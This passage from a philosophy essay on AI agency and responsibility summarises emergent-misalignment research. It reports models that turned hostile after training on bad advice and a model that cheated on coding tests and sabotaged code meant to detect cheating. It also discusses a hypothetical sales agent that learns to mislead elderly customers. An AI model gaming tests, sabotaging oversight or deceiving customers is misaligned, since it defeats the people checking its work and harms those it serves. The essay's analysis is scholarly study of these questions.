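Later work made the effect easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave harmful or hostile answers about 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous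 characters in the training texts largely controlled the behaviour. They also undid most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately used bad training examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for something similar in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. In 12% of trials in one test, it sabotaged research code meant to help detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75%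 to 90%.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how reliably it shows in suitable conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions brings it out. A glass breaks almost every time it falls on stone, so its fragility is strong. The tendency that Betley and colleagues found was fairly weak, since most answers were normal, but robust, since it appeared in conversations unrelated to code.

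These results suggest that training can give a language model a general tendency, a little like a character trait, that explains many different kinds of harm. This counts against the idea that the model just repeats the kind of behaviour it saw in training. But the results don't establish that models have characters. A few hundred training examples can reverse the tendency, whereas Victor's indifference would be much harder to change, and researchers don't yet agree on what the tendency consists of.

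### Whose tendencies are they?

The ranking system's indifference plausibly belongs to the people who built it, because engineers wrote an objective that includes clicks but not distress. This is less plausible for emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues knew they were rewarding a model for cheating, but they did not build in the sabotage. Parents also shape their children's habits, and we don't conclude that those habits belong to the parents.

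Parents, however, don't usually rewrite their children's attitudes overnight. Additional training looks more like what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth, and Mele denied that her new values were really hers. But Beth already had a life and values of her own, which the brainwashers overrode. A language model may have had nothing comparable before its training, so it is unclear what the training bypassed.

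A tendency that isn't the designers' may still not belong to the system in the sense that matters for agency. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems have no mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. She thinks they lack mental states whether having them depends on how we can best interpret a system's behaviour or on what it represents internally. If she is right, no existing system passes Davidson's test.

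Someone who thinks agency doesn't require intention could reply that this excludes only one kind of agency. For Alvarez and Hyman, even acid acts when it dissolves zinc. The systems discussed here do more than acid, since they adjust to feedback and keep pursuing an outcome when circumstances change. But the weaker the conditions we set for agency, the less it means to say that a system exercised agency in harming someone, and the further that claim is from giving us a reason to blame the system.

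A different objection is that an AI system has nothing at stake. Alessandra feels terrible when she finds her dog unconscious, but the ranking system loses nothing when a user can't sleep. Chai and Railton say that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or emotions, and only imitate traits like supportiveness in a shallow way.

It isn't obvious that agency requires any of this. Semler herself argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious, although she thinks unconscious agents couldn't fill every role in the moral community. Many people think accountability depends on wrongdoers suffering for what they did. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that we may want wrongdoers to suffer because we hope to make them care. If there were another way to make an AI system respond to the harm it causes, its inability to suffer might matter less. This is plausible if blame is only a means of improving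 people's conduct. But the person whose sleep the system ruined may want someone to recognise what they did to her, and retraining the software wouldn't provide that.

### Agency as something people ascribe

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, and that it depends on who is judging and in what circumstances. They think all the accounts so far are mistaken to treat agency as something a system has, whether in full or to some degree. Some languages mark agency in their grammar, so that "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". Anthropologists have used such markings to study whom speakers treat as responsible. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

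On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming more "agentic", and we should ask instead when people start to treat them as agents and who benefits. Timaite and Castelle suspect that companies benefit, because people who hear that "the agent" caused the harm may be slower to blame the firm that built and sold it.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word. In the ranking case, a spokesperson who says "the algorithm decided to show her those posts" may draw attention away from the people who decided what the algorithm should maximise. That doesn't mean everything about agency depends on how people see it. Whether the ranking system would switch to item B if A became more upsetting is a fact about the system, and anyone who tested this would get the same result. But whether the system can therefore be held to account may depend on other people.

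Timaite and Castelle's worry also arises without their theory. A company could use the formal test in the same self-serving way, by pointing out that its software never intended to upset anyone. That would be true according to the test, but it would have no bearing on whether the company should have tried to find out if the software could upset people.

### What the designers do

Even if the software isn't to blame, on Davidson's test distressing the users may be something the designers did, though unintentionally, because they released the system on purpose. Similarly, someone who sets a trap in a barn injures whoever walks into it, even if the person who set it is asleep at the time.

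The designers might object that the software's choice came between their work and the harm, much as Jones, in Davidson's example, gets Smith to shoot Clifford but has not shot Clifford himself. If they were right, companies could disown more harm by making their systems more independent, which is what Timaite and Castelle fear.

The objection is weak because Smith can answer for his choice. He knew what he was doing, he could have refused, and we can ask him why he didn't. None of this is true of the ranking system, so we can't attribute the harm to the system instead of its designers in the way that we attribute the shooting to Smith instead of Jones. Even in Smith's case, Jones is still to blame for getting him to shoot.

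Linda Eggert's "Autonomised Harming" considers more serious cases, in which self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are left to decide whether to harm people, and whom. She points out that we normally judge whether harming someone is permissible by the rights and duties of those involved, and that AI systems have neither. A soldier may have a duty not to fire at a civilian, but an autonomous weapon doesn't, so the duties have to belong to the people who design it, buy it and send it out.

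The engineers of a self-driving car decide months in advance how it will trade off sudden stops against the risk of a collision, and their decision applies to everyone the car encounters. A driver who swerves, by contrast, decides in the moment, with a particular pedestrian in front of her. Similarly, an engineer who sets the weight on distress to 0.5 decides how much distress is worth a click for every user at once, without having any of them in mind.

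Semler argues that leaving moral decisions to AI is wrong even if the system decides reliably, because it turns what ought to be an action into mere behaviour. On her view, nobody acts when the ranking system shows a particular user a particular post. But somebody acted earlier, by deciding to let the system choose.

The engineers in the ranking case never set a weight for distress because it did not occur to them that distress was relevant. This is an unwitting omission, so the accounts of human lapses apply directly. If the engineers had routinely tested earlier products for effects on users and forgot to do so this time, Raz could say that a secure competence failed. If someone raised the possibility at a meeting and they couldn't be bothered to look into it, their omission expresses indifference. If nobody in the field could have predicted the harm, they may have an excuse. The effects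 that Betley and colleagues found were unpredictable in this way in early 2025, but a developer who ignored them today could hardly claim the same excuse.

### Law without machine minds

The lawyers Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law can deal with such harm without deciding whether machines have intentions. Their 2024 article, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describes two strategies that the law already uses for entities with no intentions, or no single intention, according to Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent*. The law can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold people to a standard of reasonable behaviour. In the ranking case, a court following the second strategy would ask whether a reasonable company would have checked how the ranking affected its users, and wouldn't need to consider the software's mind.

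Gervais and Nay think the law may have a use for machine intentions even though machines lack mental states. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what is going on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe he meant it. American law also allows "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human reviews. The necessary intent comes from the decision to use the system for that purpose.

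They therefore propose that courts treat what an AI system does as intentional for some legal purposes and not for others, and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. To support this, they ran two experiments, and they take the results as evidence that AI agents keep to an objective through a series of failures and devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. But they reject making AI systems legal persons, arguing that existing agency and company law can serve the same purpose and leave human beings responsible.

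Chai and Railton compare AI agents to corporations, which the law fines, breaks up and declares bankrupt without assuming they have moral emotions or a unified mind. They think the law could hold AI agents accountable in much the same way. The comparison is weak at present because a corporation has its own money and managers who want to keep it. If a court fined the ranking system, the company would pay, so fining the company directly is simpler.

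The choice between these proposals matters most when the law requires intent. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sell insurance, and the agent learns to mislead elderly customers because this closes more sales. No employee wanted this or knew about it. Under a standard of reasonable behaviour, the company may have been careless. On Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could in principle treat the deception as intentional and attribute it to the company, which might make the company liable for fraud. The formal test would support this, because misleading customers is how the agent gets them to buy, and it would have no need to mislead them if they were going to buy anyway.

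This approach would help less in the first version of the ranking case. Even if a court attributed all the software's intentions to the company, it would find only an intention to get clicks, and would still have to ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.
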